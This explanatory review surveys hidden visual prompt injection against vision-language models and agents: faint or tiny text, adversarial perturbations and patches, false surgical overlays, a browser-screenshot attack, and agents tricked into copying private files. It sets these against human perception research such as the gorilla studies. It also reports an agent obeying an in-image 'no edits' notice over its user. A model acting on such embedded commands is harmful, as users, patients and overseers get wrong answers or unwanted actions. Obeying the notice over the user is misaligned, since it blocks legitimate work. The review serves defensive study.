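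In many fonts, lowercase letters are only about half as tall as the stated font size. The second column below uses that estimate to show what a person would see from 60 cm away.

| Font size | Lowercase letters, at the eye | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pixels | 4.3 arcminutes | 0.3% | 1.2% | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| 8 pixels | 5.7 arcminutes | 3.5% | 10.5% | 67.9% | 40.8% |
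| 10 pixels | 7.2 arcminutes | 6.4% | 21.6% | 73.5% | 43.1% |
| 20 pixels | 14.3 arcminutes | 7.7% | 16.4% | 73.8% | 48.2% |

Compliance rises steeply between 6 and 10 pixels and then levels off. The average person's limit of 6.1 arcminutes falls in the same range. So when the person and the model are both given the picture at full size, text that is too small for a person to read at a normal distance is often too small for these models as well. That protection is lost if the person sees only a shrunken preview.

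The rates depend on both whether a model can read the text and whether it complies, so they don't measure legibility alone. GPT-4o complied with 35.6% of the same requests when they were typed, far more than when they appeared in images at any font size, which suggests that it often read the image and refused. Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues also caution that other fonts, colours and backgrounds could give different results.

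*Image-based Prompt Injection*, from March 2026, found a similar collapse in the attack's success rate as text shrank on GPT-4-turbo, then about two years old. The attack succeeded in 38% of 800 attempts at the largest of five text sizes, 10% at the middle size and 0% at the smallest. The text was neon purple and in the centre of the picture. The test shows that shrinking the text makes the attack fail, but not that a person would have missed the larger text.

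Chen and colleagues also tried smaller text on their three 2026 models, and the effect varied by model. With an 8-pixel font, the success rate fell from 47% to 7% on Claude Opus 4.7 and to 5% on GPT-5.5, but only from 85% to 76% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Lowercase letters in such a font are near the limit of human acuity at 60 cm, so small text remains a concern for Gemini even when the reviewer has the full-size image.

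### Faint text and the models that read it

Glare and screen settings don't affect a model. The difference between pixel values of 250 and 255 is always in the data, though the model may not have learned to use it. If the letters and background have exactly the same value, the picture contains no readable text. "White text on white" in an image must therefore mean near-white text, unless the file stores the words separately.

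Cheng and colleagues tested whether models from 2024 and early 2025 could repeat a command hidden as near-white text on white, near-black text on black, or text at 25% opacity. The near-white text had the same values as in the calculation above. Most models repeated the command accurately in most cases, especially when the text was near-white or near-black. This is good evidence that models can read text at about 4% contrast, but repeating a command on request is different from obeying it.

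Reducing the text's opacity from 100% to 25% cut the attack's success rate from 90% to 49% on Qwen2.5-VL-72B and from 69% to 25% on LLaVA-1.6-72B. But black text at 25% opacity on a white page still has a contrast of nearly 50%. Anyone who looked at it could read it, so we can infer little from these results about text that people can't see.

The colour tests in *Image-based Prompt Injection* have the same problem. The researchers coloured the text slightly lighter than the average of the region around it, and the most effective version succeeded 64% of the time on GPT-4-turbo. When the text had exactly the average colour, the rate was 18%. A method that blended each pixel of the text into the picture never succeeded more than 10% of the time.

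They describe the text as nearly invisible. Yet their illustration of the colouring shows a letter with a value of about 57 on a dark patch with an average value of about 37. The letter emits more than twice as much light as the patch. The same step on a light grey background gives a contrast of over 20%. Background texture can mask letters, and these were often small, but many were probably legible to someone looking straight at them. The model also received no user request that could compete with the hidden command.

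#### Screenshots and scans

Attacks with faint text have also worked in real products. *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (Chaikin and Sahib, October 2025) describes a weakness in Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in AI assistant. When a user takes a screenshot of a web page that contains commands in faint light blue on yellow and asks a question about it, the assistant treats the commands as the user's own and acts on them with the browser's tools.

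The choice of colours may partly explain why the text was hard to see. Blue contributes only about 7% of a white pixel's brightness, so two colours can differ greatly in blue but hardly at all in brightness. The eye is poor at resolving fine detail from colour alone, but the software receives the blue values intact.

Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which makes a competing browser. They demonstrated the attack but did not report a success rate. They notified Perplexity on 1 October and published on 21 October. They also found that another AI browser, Fellou, had some resistance to hidden commands but could be misled by visible ones, so attackers don't always need to hide the text.

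The most detailed study of faint text in professional images is *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025). It covers 594 attacks on four models from 2024, using 18 images of confirmed cancers, including CT scans, ultrasound images and tissue slides. The injected text was an instruction to report that the organ looked healthy.

| Model | Cancers missed without an attack | Cancers missed with an attack |
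|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Low-contrast and tiny text did about as much harm as large, clear text on GPT-4o and Reka Core. Low contrast weakened the attack on the Claude models. Claude 3 Opus missed 69% of cancers with high-contrast text but only 14% with low-contrast text, which is below its miss rate without an attack. With so few images, the drop below the no-attack rate could be chance, but there is no sign that the faint text affected this model.

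Clusmann and colleagues also used a second copy of each model as a supervisor, which checked the image for malicious content and then either repeated or replaced the first answer. This did not significantly help Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core. The supervisor reads the same image, so the same text can mislead it. Adding instructions about ethical behaviour to the prompt gave the only clear improvement, cutting the attack success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%.

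#### Newer models

The evidence on newer models is mixed. In July 2026, IT-Online reported that DeepKeep, a security vendor with a commercial interest in the problem, claimed near-invisible text had worked against GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one test, a developer asked for a simple information page, and the model also added a login system that gave the attacker full access to the site. DeepKeep says success rates varied, but the report gives no figures, so the attack might work most of the time or only occasionally.

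Chen and colleagues put the command on a dark strip and lightened the strip in steps until it nearly matched the page. The attack's success rate fell from 47% to 0% on both Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but only from 85% to 77% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The experiment doesn't show whether Claude and GPT failed to read the faint text or read it and gave it less weight. Either way, an attacker who faded the text to hide it from people would have made the attack much less effective on two of the three models.

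### Restoring text that a model can't read

Blur also makes text hard to read. In Cisco's tests, heavy blur cut compliance from 18.0% to 0.7% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 74.5% to 26.7% on Mistral-Large-3. Halving the contrast had little effect on any of the four models, but people can easily read text at half contrast too.

In a follow-up paper, *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026) studied small computed changes to the pixels of such images. Cisco's *Reading Between the Pixels*, a pair of blog posts on the research, reports results for 50 harmful requests that GPT-4o and Claude had followed as typed text but not as degraded images. After the changes, Claude complied with 28% of the heavily blurred requests, and GPT-4o complied with 16% of those rotated by 90 degrees.

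Some of the improvement came from better reading. With heavy blur, Claude returned nothing for 14 of the 50 images, down from 39. With 6-pixel text, GPT-4o's reading failures fell from 35 to 10, but it refused most of the requests it could now read. Its refusals rose from 10 to 28, and only one attack succeeded.

The starting rates of 0% exaggerate the effect a little, because the researchers chose requests that had already failed, and some of those might have succeeded unchanged on a second attempt. Cisco says the changes don't make the text more legible to people. If so, a blurred image could carry text that a model can read and a person can't, although the person would still see something blurred.

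### Has anyone checked what people can see?

Most of these studies assume that people can't see the text.

| Source | How the text was hidden | Basis for saying that people would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Chaikin and Sahib | Light blue on yellow | Assertion |
| Clusmann and colleagues | Low contrast or tiny letters | Assertion; the published figure uses higher contrast so that readers can see the text |
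| Cheng and colleagues | Low opacity, near-white or near-black | Assertion, with example images |
| *Image-based Prompt Injection* | Colours close to the background | Assertion, plus a measure of how much the pixels changed |
| Cisco | Tiny, blurred or rotated text | Assertion |
| IT-Online, on DeepKeep | Near-white on white | Vendor's assertion |

Surveys of real attacks rely on similar assumptions. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) examined injected commands on web pages and used several criteria to classify text as non-visible, including extremely small size and too little contrast with the background. These criteria are sensible for sorting a large collection of pages, but they don't measure how many people would have noticed the text.

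In *Visual Bias Injection Attacks on Image Editing Pipelines via Hidden Cue Amplification*, Sun, Rajan and colleagues (2026) added faint shapes, such as a car maker's logo, to images and asked 30 volunteers whether they could notice them. The researchers then gave the images to AI editors from 2025, mainly Gemini 2.5 Flash, with ordinary requests such as adding a car.

When each colour value differed from its surroundings by 5, between 70% and 88% of the cues stayed hidden from the volunteers, depending on the shape. When the difference was twice as large, between 30% and 67% stayed hidden.

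A difference of 5 is the same as that between near-white text and a white page. It gives a contrast of about 4% near white and about 9% on a mid-grey background, both well above the threshold for large letters. Many of these cues were probably visible to someone who knew where to look, yet most volunteers missed them. This suggests people notice far less in practice than contrast thresholds predict. The volunteers also knew they were looking for a pattern, so ordinary users would probably miss even more.

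The editor often responded to cues that the volunteers missed. For images whose weaker cues went unnoticed, Gemini drew the attacker's shape an average of 46.7 percentage points more often than it did without a cue. So at some levels of contrast, most people see nothing unusual but a model still responds.

The cues were shapes rather than written commands, and they worked mainly when the user asked for something related. In a test with an even fainter car logo, Gemini reproduced the logo in 45% of edits that added a car but only 3% of edits that added a laptop. The logo appeared in 45% of the car edits on plain backgrounds and 1% on textured ones, so the model would probably miss such a faint cue too in a busy picture, such as one of a street market.

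## Hidden content that does not look like an instruction

A reviewer who opens the market photograph at full size on a good monitor and looks at the top margin can still fail to realise that anything there is meant for the model. Realising this is the fourth condition for a catch.

Two kinds of content can influence a model without looking like an instruction. One is an adversarial perturbation, a change to the pixels that an attacker has computed to alter the model's output. A reviewer who notices it usually sees only grain or an odd texture. The other is readable text that seems to belong in the picture, such as a caption, a sign or a machine readout. A reviewer can read every word and see no reason to object.

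### How small changes add up

Research on perturbations often limits how far any pixel value may move. Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models*, write this as

x′ = x + δ, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the original image as a list of pixel values, δ is the list of changes, and x′ is the altered image. ‖δ‖∞ is the largest single change, ignoring its sign, and ε is the limit on that change. Several studies set ε to 16 on the scale from 0 to 255, so a pixel value of 200 can range from 184 to 216 after the change.

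Changing one pixel by that much has almost no effect on the model. But an image encoder computes weighted sums over many pixel values, and small changes add up if they all push a sum in the same direction. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, three for each pixel. A simplified encoder might compute one sum, in which each value has a weight of either +0.001 or −0.001. If every value moves by 16 in a random direction, the changes mostly cancel and the sum typically shifts by about 6. If every value instead moves up by 16 where its weight is positive and down by 16 where its weight is negative, the sum shifts by 0.001 × 16 × 150,528, or about 2,400. A person might find the two altered images equally grainy.

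Real encoders are more complicated, but the same principle applies. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate whether to raise or lower each pixel's values so that the encoder produces vectors quite different from those of the original picture.

An adversarial patch limits the area of the change instead of its size. Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, a study of patches designed to escape notice, use the formula

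x̂ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ

where x̂ is the altered image and m is a mask that equals 1 inside the patch and 0 everywhere else. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the lists position by position. In this formula, δ contains the patch's own pixel values, which replace the original ones inside the patch. The rest of the picture stays the same.

### Images that steer the answer

A perturbation can work much like a prompt. Developers sometimes steer language models with soft prompts, which are vectors placed alongside those of the user's text that don't correspond to any words. An outsider can't insert vectors into someone else's model, but can supply an image, which the encoder will turn into vectors.

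Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, used hidden content of this kind to control models' responses about a picture. They tested three open models, now old, with twelve goals, including a positive tone, a political slant, a change of language and added advertising.

With the attack, MiniGPT-4 answered in Spanish 80% of the time, InstructBLIP 37% and LLaVA 21%; none of them did so without it. The advertising appeared in 51%, 49% and 33% of their answers, compared with 36%, 1% and 9% when it was requested openly in the text prompt. Tone was harder to control. The share of positive answers from MiniGPT-4 rose from 18% to 44%, but the share of negative answers from LLaVA rose only from 3% to 5%.

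In the researchers' tests, all three models failed to recognise even black text on a white background, so they were not reading hidden words. Poor reading may make a model safer from written commands, but it does not protect against perturbations.

The answers also stayed on topic, and another model judged about 96% of them relevant to the question and the image. A user who asks about a falling share price and gets a sensible but rosy answer has little reason to suspect the chart.

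Images made for MiniGPT-4 often worked on other open models but failed on GPT-4o, which gave positive answers 23% of the time, compared with 28% for unaltered images. Saving the images as JPEGs cut MiniGPT-4's rate of positive answers from 44% to 23%, close to its normal 18%. Halving ε from 32 to 16, which makes the change harder to see, cut the rate to 26%.

Zhang and colleagues did not test whether people noticed the changes. The altered images scored only about 0.35 against the originals on a common measure of structural similarity, where identical images score 1. A careful viewer might well have seen noise in them, but would probably have blamed a poor camera or heavy compression. The viewer could not have told from the noise that it meant "answer in Spanish".

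### Commercial models and agents

Ding and colleagues attacked four commercial models without access to their internal workings. In one test, the models captioned 100 images, and the researchers tried to make them produce a particular sentence. In another, the models answered 100 questions about images, and the researchers tried to make them give a particular wrong answer.

| Model | Success rate, captions | Success rate, questions |
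|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 81% | 79% |
| Claude 4.5 | 7% | 2% |

The caption success rates make the attacks look more effective than they were. An attack counted as a success if a judging model scored the output's similarity to the attacker's sentence above 0.3. The average score on GPT-4o was 0.34, so even the successful attacks averaged below 0.5. In the question test the average was 0.82, so the successes there were close to exact matches.

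The images also contained very faint lettering, within the same limit of 16. Without the lettering, the caption rate on GPT-4o fell from 74% to 54%. The study measured only what the models said, not whether an agent would act on it. All four models now have successors.

Other perturbations have been much less effective against models they weren't made for. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) made perturbations that misled an open Qwen model in 94% of cases but GPT-4o in about 1%.

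An attack's reported success rate also depends on what the study counts as success. *VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) compared 6,615 pairs of answers from four open models, with one answer in each pair responding to a clean image and the other to an altered image. The answers differed in 66.4% of pairs, but only 50 of the answers to altered images (0.756%) contained anything resembling the attacker's content, and two contained it word for word. Counting every changed answer as a success would have made the attack look very dangerous, when most of these images merely confused the model.

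An agent can also produce an attacker's command without carrying it out. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) placed patches on web pages that computer-use agents visited while doing harmless tasks. Across 600 cases with five open models, the model produced the attacker's text in 84.5%, the agent's software accepted it as an action in 47.0%, and the action had its intended effect, such as copying a private file, in 20.3%. One model produced the text every time, but the attack never had any real effect.

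These patches were fragile. Each one targeted a specific model and a specific place on the page. In one test, a patch worked in 11 of 12 attempts at its original position and in none of 96 attempts at eight other positions. An attacker who can't predict the page layout would therefore struggle to use such a patch.

In one successful run, the agent opened a terminal, copied the file and then went back to the user's task. Inspecting the web page would have revealed no command, though anyone watching the screen could have seen the agent type one.

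### Can people see the changes?

A small ε doesn't prove that people can't see a perturbation, though studies often treat it as proof, as Ding and colleagues do with their limit of 16. If all the pixel values in a region shifted by 16 in the same direction, the region's contrast with its surroundings would be about 13% near white and 30% on mid-grey, well above the threshold for large letters. Perturbations are harder to see than that because they usually vary from pixel to pixel, and the eye is less sensitive to fine patterns, but experiments are needed to measure how much harder.

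Dutta and Zhang ran a study with 28 participants. All had a background in machine learning, and 82% were familiar with adversarial examples. Each saw 20 pairs of images, with a clean image next to an altered one. Half of the pairs used the new patches and half used an older method. Participants could say that the left image, the right image, both or neither looked altered.

They correctly picked out the new patches 4.2% of the time (about 12 of 280 judgements), even though these patches covered 14% of the image. The rate for the older method was 94.5%.

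The older method kept every change within 16, the same limit that Ding and colleagues rely on. The new method had no such limit, but took account of where people are least sensitive to changes, such as areas of busy texture. So the size of the largest change is a poor guide to what people will notice. The comparison is imperfect because a patch has edges that people may notice, while a perturbation spread over the whole image has none.

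Participants may have noticed something even though they scored only 4.2%. Guessing between left and right every time would have scored about 50%. They scored far lower because they could answer that both images looked clean, and a person with a faint suspicion may prefer that answer to a guess. A test that forced them to choose a side would show whether they had noticed anything.

Still, the conditions favoured the participants. They knew that some images were altered, and they had a clean copy for comparison, which a reviewer almost never has. If they missed these patches, a user glancing at the market photograph would probably miss them too.

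It is much less clear whether the result applies to hidden instructions. The patches made image classifiers give a wrong label, such as "toaster", or face-recognition systems name the wrong person. Getting a language model to produce a whole command is harder and may require a more visible change. The patches in *AgentHijack* could change pixel values by up to about 32, twice the limit of the older method that participants usually spotted. Liu and colleagues measured how agents responded to those patches but did not measure how people responded.

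The experiment also tested only whether people could tell that an image had changed. A reviewer who notices a strange patch of texture still has to recognize that it could steer a model. These participants had the training to do so, which most users and clinicians lack.

### Readable text that looks as if it belongs

Attackers don't have to hide text that looks normal. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, tested this on 100 short video clips of surgery and colonoscopy. They asked four models to do tasks such as finding polyps, spotting bleeding and checking for a needle left in the patient. They then added text to the clips stating a false result, as though other software had already done the check.

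With this text on screen throughout, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy across all tasks fell from 80% to 50%, and the other three models' accuracy fell to between 16% and 24%. When the text appeared only in the last frame, which lasted a twenty-fifth of a second in most of the clips, GPT-o4-mini-high's accuracy still fell from 65% to 39%.

For bleeding, the researchers also tried two less conspicuous designs. One looked like routine equipment information, such as a gas-flow reading, and the other was red text a fifth the size of the standard overlay. The table shows how often each model correctly reported visible bleeding.

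| Model | No attack | Conspicuous overlay | Device-information style | Small red text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 57% | 90% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 77% | 93% | 87% |
| GPT-o4-mini-high | 80% | 50% | 50% | 73% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 100% | 42% | 58% | 88% |

The conspicuous overlay was usually the most effective attack, except on GPT-o4-mini-high, which the device-style text misled just as often. On the two Gemini models, making the text blend in removed most of its effect.

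These figures come from only ten clips, each run three times, so some of the differences amount to two or three answers. Qwen's baseline is also uncertain, since it appears as 92% elsewhere in the study.

The small red text had a font size of about 1% of the picture's height, so on a 27-inch monitor 1.5 metres away, its lowercase letters would span roughly 4 arcminutes, too small for most people to read. The device-style text would get past even a surgeon who could read it, because an operating-theatre display normally contains readouts.

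The researchers did not test whether clinicians would notice such text. They infer that the surgical team would find it hard to detect, and conclude that human oversight of the video is not a sufficient safeguard. That is plausible, but a surgeon who knows the equipment well might spot an unfamiliar readout immediately or notice that it contradicts the blood on the screen.

The researchers consider a compromised connection between the camera system and the model a realistic attack route. If an attacker added the text there, it could reach the model without appearing on the monitor in the theatre, and the team would have no chance to notice it, however it was styled.

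Asking the model to explain its answer doesn't reliably expose the problem either. When the researchers had the models assess colour, flow, source and quantity before giving a verdict, the overlay affected those steps too. GPT-o4-mini-high assessed the flow of blood correctly in 73% of cases without the overlay and 37% with it. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the text disrupts the model's perception. The model may also be relying on the false result and then describing the scene to match. Either way, a clinician would read a coherent explanation for a wrong answer.

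### When an ordinary sign is an attack

The surgical overlays contained false claims rather than instructions, so a reviewer looking for commands would have found none. More generally, the 2026 paper *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that false data can harm an agent's work even if the agent never follows an outside instruction.

The opposite case is harmless text worded as an order. Suppose a stall in the market photograph has a card that reads "Pay before you eat". The model treats the words as content if it mentions the card in its summary or leaves it out, but as a command if it asks the user for money.

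Models differ in how they handle such text. In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) placed written notes where robots could see them. When a robot's model obeyed a note, it almost always mentioned the note in its reasoning, but it also often mentioned notes it did not obey.

Developers would like to build the distinction between instructions and data into the model. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) gave instruction tokens and data tokens different representations in language models, which made the models more resistant to prompt injection.

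But treating all text in a picture as data causes problems, because some signs should change what a model does. Chang and colleagues give the example of a sign telling a driver to turn right. The same words could direct a car around a roadblock, refer to a car park unrelated to the journey, or send the car off a cliff. They therefore classify a sign as helpful or misleading by the consequences of following it.

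In their tests, a driving model turned right because of a roadside advertisement and also drove past a "Road Closed" sign. When they filtered every embedded instruction out of the images given to a photo-editing agent, it stopped following misleading text, but it also stopped following helpful text. A system that first checked whether each instruction fit the user's request did much better. With this system and plain text overlays, the agent followed 99% of the helpful instructions and about 1% of the misleading ones.

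That result depends on what the researchers considered helpful. They classified a notice forbidding edits as helpful, so the agent was supposed to obey it over the user. Someone editing their own photograph might disagree, and an attacker could add the same notice to block legitimate work.

Consequences also don't show whether anyone intended harm. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) describes prompt injection as the work of an adversary. By that standard, an advertisement that misdirects a car is an attack if someone put it there to make the car turn, and otherwise a dangerous accident. *CHAI* (2025) studies deliberate attacks of this kind, which use signs that people can read.

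The card on the market stall would likewise become an attack if someone placed or reworded it to make a model depart from the user's request. A reviewer can't always tell from the photograph whether this happened, because the stallholder and the attacker might write the same card.

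## Visible content that people do not notice

Suppose the command in the top margin of the market photograph is in dark letters, large enough to read comfortably, and the user has opened the picture at full size. Anyone who looked at the margin could read the command, but the user is thinking about the stalls and may not notice it.

Inattentional blindness is psychologists' term for failing to notice a plainly visible thing while attending to something else. It differs from being unable to see the thing, because the person would usually find it quickly if told to look for it.

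According to *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024), a test of inattentional blindness must use an entirely unexpected object and give participants a main task that does not require them to find it. The researchers must also establish directly whether each person noticed the object. Each person can take such a test only once, because anyone who has been surprised starts to watch for the next surprise. By this definition, the clearest case is a user who has never heard of hidden instructions and overlooks one. An auditor who knows about them and overlooks one has failed at a search instead.

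### The gorilla experiment

Simons and Chabris (1999), in *Gorillas in our midst*, analysed the answers of 192 people who had watched a 75-second video of two teams, one in white and one in black, passing basketballs. Each viewer counted one team's passes or, in a harder version, counted its bounced and thrown passes separately. After about 45 seconds, a woman in a gorilla suit or a woman with an open umbrella spent 5 seconds walking through the players. The researchers then asked viewers up to four questions, starting with whether they had noticed anything unusual and ending with whether they had seen a gorilla (or a woman with an umbrella).

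Overall, 54% of viewers noticed the intruder. The rate varied with what they saw and what they were doing.

| What the researchers varied | Noticed more often | Noticed less often |
|---|---|---|
| The intruder | Umbrella, 65% | Gorilla, 44% |
| The counting task | One count, 64% | Two counts, 45% |
| The video | Ordinary filming, 67% | Transparent films overlaid, 42% |
| The team watched (gorilla videos only) | Black, 58% | White, 27% |

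The last row shows that people are more likely to notice things that resemble what they are attending to. The gorilla was black, and viewers following black shirts noticed it about twice as often. If this carries over to photographs, a user who wants the prices from a picture of a menu is more likely to notice a stray line of text than a user who wants to know about the food.

Extra viewing time may do little to help people notice unexpected content. In *Now or never* (Wood and Simons, 2019), participants counted how often moving shapes bounced off the edges of a screen while an unexpected cross drifted past. Of those who had 5 seconds to see it, 44.0% noticed the cross, compared with 38.5% of those who had 2.67 seconds, a difference that could be due to chance. Most people who noticed the cross did so soon after it appeared. A user who studies the stalls in the photograph for longer may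 therefore be little more likely to notice what is in the margin. But the counting task kept participants busy throughout, and a user with nothing to count may eventually look at the margin.

### Unseen, forgotten or unreported

Simons and Chabris describe an earlier experiment that makes it unlikely that viewers see the gorilla and immediately forget it. The researchers stopped a similar video while the woman with the umbrella was halfway across, so viewers had almost no time to forget her. Only 7% of these viewers mentioned her, although they could describe where the players were. Among those who saw the whole video, 35% mentioned her.

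A more serious objection is that people may answer "no" because they are unsure. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) tested this in five experiments with more than 25,000 people. In the first, participants judged which arm of a briefly flashed cross was longer, and on the final trial a red line appeared to one side. Afterwards, 28.6% said that they had noticed nothing unusual. When the researchers asked these people which side the line had been on, 63.6% answered correctly. Guessing would give 50%, so this is about the result we would expect if 27% had known the answer and the rest had guessed.

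In some experiments, the researchers also showed part of the group no extra object. This let them separate people's ability to detect the object from their willingness to say "yes", using two standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

H is the share of people who say "yes" when the object is there, and F is the share who say "yes" when it isn't. The function z converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ of 0 means people can't tell the two cases apart, and a positive c means they lean towards "no". In the last experiment, in which a coloured shape crossed the screen for 5 seconds, H was 71% and F was about 7%. That gives a d′ of 2.0 and a c of 0.45, so people could usually detect the shape but were reluctant to say so.

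Inattention therefore seems to weaken perception without abolishing it, but what remains is of little use for catching hidden text. People who had denied noticing the coloured shape scored a d′ of only 0.23 when asked what shape it was, equivalent to about 55% correct on a choice between two, which is far too weak for reading a sentence. The reluctance to say "yes" may matter more in practice. A reviewer who faintly sensed something in the margin might not mention it if asked on a form whether anything looked odd, but might if asked which margins contain text.

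### Expert reviewers

Trained observers also miss visible content. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of lung scans for nodules, which are small abnormal growths. The last set contained an image of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists (83%) missed it, as did all 25 people without medical training. Eye tracking showed that more than half of the radiologists who missed the gorilla had looked directly at it.

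With only 24 radiologists, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 93%. Hults and colleagues add that the researchers asked three increasingly specific questions but did not say which answers counted as noticing. In *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, Wolfe (2016) suggests that most of the radiologists missed the gorilla because they were looking for small, round, white things, and it was big, irregular and black.

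In a much larger study, which Hults and colleagues review, researchers put a gorilla's head in the shadow of the heart on a chest X-ray. Only 34 of 699 anaesthesiologists and trainees (4.9%) reported it. However, the study was an online survey about managing surgery, and the researchers only asked for comments on the case, so some participants may have noticed the gorilla without mentioning it.

Radiologists also miss things that matter to patients. In *The invisible breast cancer* (Williams, Carrigan and colleagues, 2021), 50 radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules. The final scan also showed a large breast mass, which 66% did not report, and swollen lymph nodes, which 30% did not. Hults and colleagues caution that a radiologist who spotted one of these problems may have started to look for others, so the figures are not a pure measure of inattentional blindness.

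The closest experiment to a hidden instruction used written text. In *Don't blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) gave 90 physicians 12 minutes to read and respond to four radiology reports. One report contained an extra sentence, either a line from the television series *Doctor Who* or a normal eye examination finding. The physicians picked out the television line in 33 of 44 cases (75%) but the eye finding in only 10 of 46 (22%). Text that fits its surroundings is evidently much easier to overlook, even for people who have been asked to read it.

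The researchers did not ask directly about the extra sentence, so the true rates of noticing it may be higher. But of the 43 physicians who marked the sentence, only one mentioned contacting the radiology department, and another wrote "ha, ha, ha" beside a smiley face.

### Why position matters

People usually look near the middle of a picture first and return there often. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, which strengthens the habit. The margins get less attention, and someone who looks only briefly may not look at them.

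The useful field of view is the area in which a person can pick out a target at one glance. It shrinks when the scene is cluttered or the task is demanding. On the desktop monitor described earlier, a picture shown at 1,000 by 750 pixels spans about 24 by 18 degrees. If a reviewer can spot a line of text within 2.5 degrees of the point of gaze, each glance covers less than 5% of the picture. Covering all of it would take at least 22 glances, even if none overlapped, or about 7 seconds at three glances per second. A two-second look covers less than 30% of the picture, and most of that area will be stalls.

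Hults and colleagues review an experiment in which 73 surgeons and trainees watched a video of an operation that contained two stray objects, a suture in the centre and a swab near the edge. About 90% noticed the suture and 26% noticed the swab, but position may not explain the whole difference because the objects differed in other ways too. The effect of the viewers' task is clearer because the swab and its position were the same for everyone. Among viewers who had to count the movements of two instruments, 8% noticed the swab, compared with 47% of those who simply watched. Counting made no difference to how many noticed the suture.

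#### The edge of the picture and the edge of vision

"Peripheral" can mean at the edge of the image or at the edge of the visual field. The top margin of the photograph is always at the edge of the image, but it is at the edge of the reviewer's vision only until they look at it. In a preview 400 pixels wide and 300 high, the margin is less than 4 degrees from the centre, so it is never far from where the reviewer is looking. It is still at the edge of the image, though, away from the subject the reviewer cares about.

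A reviewer who looks straight at the line can see it sharply but may still not notice it. Simons and Chabris summarise experiments by Arien Mack and Irvin Rock that used the flashed-cross task. When people looked straight at the cross and an unexpected object appeared nearby, about 25% missed the object. When they attended to a cross off to one side and the object appeared exactly where they were looking, about 75% missed it.

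Radiology researchers use eye tracking to sort missed targets into three groups: those the searcher never looked at, those they looked at for less than about half a second, and those they examined at length but did not report. Wolfe says researchers have traditionally found the three about equally common. Telling reviewers to check the margins therefore addresses only part of the problem.

Wolfe also reports signs that radiologists leave more targets unexamined when they scroll through a stack of scans than when they read a single image, perhaps because they overestimate how much they have covered. A reviewer who zooms in on a large photograph and pans across it could easily make the same mistake.

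### Stopping after the first find

People who have found one target in an image are more likely to miss another, which is a different problem for an auditor who is deliberately searching for hidden text. Radiologists called this "satisfaction of search", on the theory that searchers feel satisfied and stop. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) traces how cognitive scientists later adopted the second, more neutral name.

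In *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) hid faint, semi-transparent faces in pictures of forests. A picture could contain an easy face, a hard one, both or neither. Sixty members of the public and a smaller group of radiologists searched for the faces, with an average of 30 seconds per picture. Both groups found the hard face less often when an easy one was also present. The effect was strongest in the people who stopped searching soonest after finding their first face.

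This revives early stopping as an explanation, which many researchers had rejected. In earlier experiments, radiologists spent as long on images with two abnormalities as on images with one, yet still missed the second. Some researchers concluded that finding one item makes people look for more of the same, while others argued that it uses up mental resources. Either explanation could be true alongside early stopping, and Hollingworth and colleagues claim only that early stopping is a substantial cause in a task like theirs, with cluttered pictures and a time limit.

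*How did I miss that?* points out that the second target in such studies is usually of the same type as the first. The findings therefore apply best to an auditor who finds one hidden line in an image and may overlook another, and less to the user, who isn't looking for text at all. Searching the whole image again after every find is a sensible precaution for the auditor.

### Words that people find and models miss

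People can be very good at spotting camouflaged content when they know what to look for. *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduced CamHarmTI, a collection of more than 4,500 posts. Each post has an image containing a camouflaged word, and an unfinished sentence at the top or bottom that becomes harmful when the word completes it. Some words are made of objects, such as shells. Others are formed by the composition of the scene, for example by people's bodies and hair, or by slight darkening of the image.

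The researchers ran two tests on people. In the uninformed test, 114 participants, 97 of them on phones, judged whether six posts were harmful. Nobody told them that the images might contain hidden words. In the informed test, four participants each searched 300 posts for camouflaged words.

| Camouflage | Uninformed people who judged the post harmful (phone / desktop) | Words found by informed people | Words found by ChatGPT-4o |
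|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 70% / 68% | 97.0% | 90.6% |
| Composition of the scene | 71% / 64% | 95.8% | 0.3% |
| Darkening | 89% / 68% | 98.3% | 6.8% |

None of the twelve models tested found more than 2.1% of the words in the second row, although the researchers had told them that the images contained text. ChatGPT-4o read every word correctly when it appeared in black on white.

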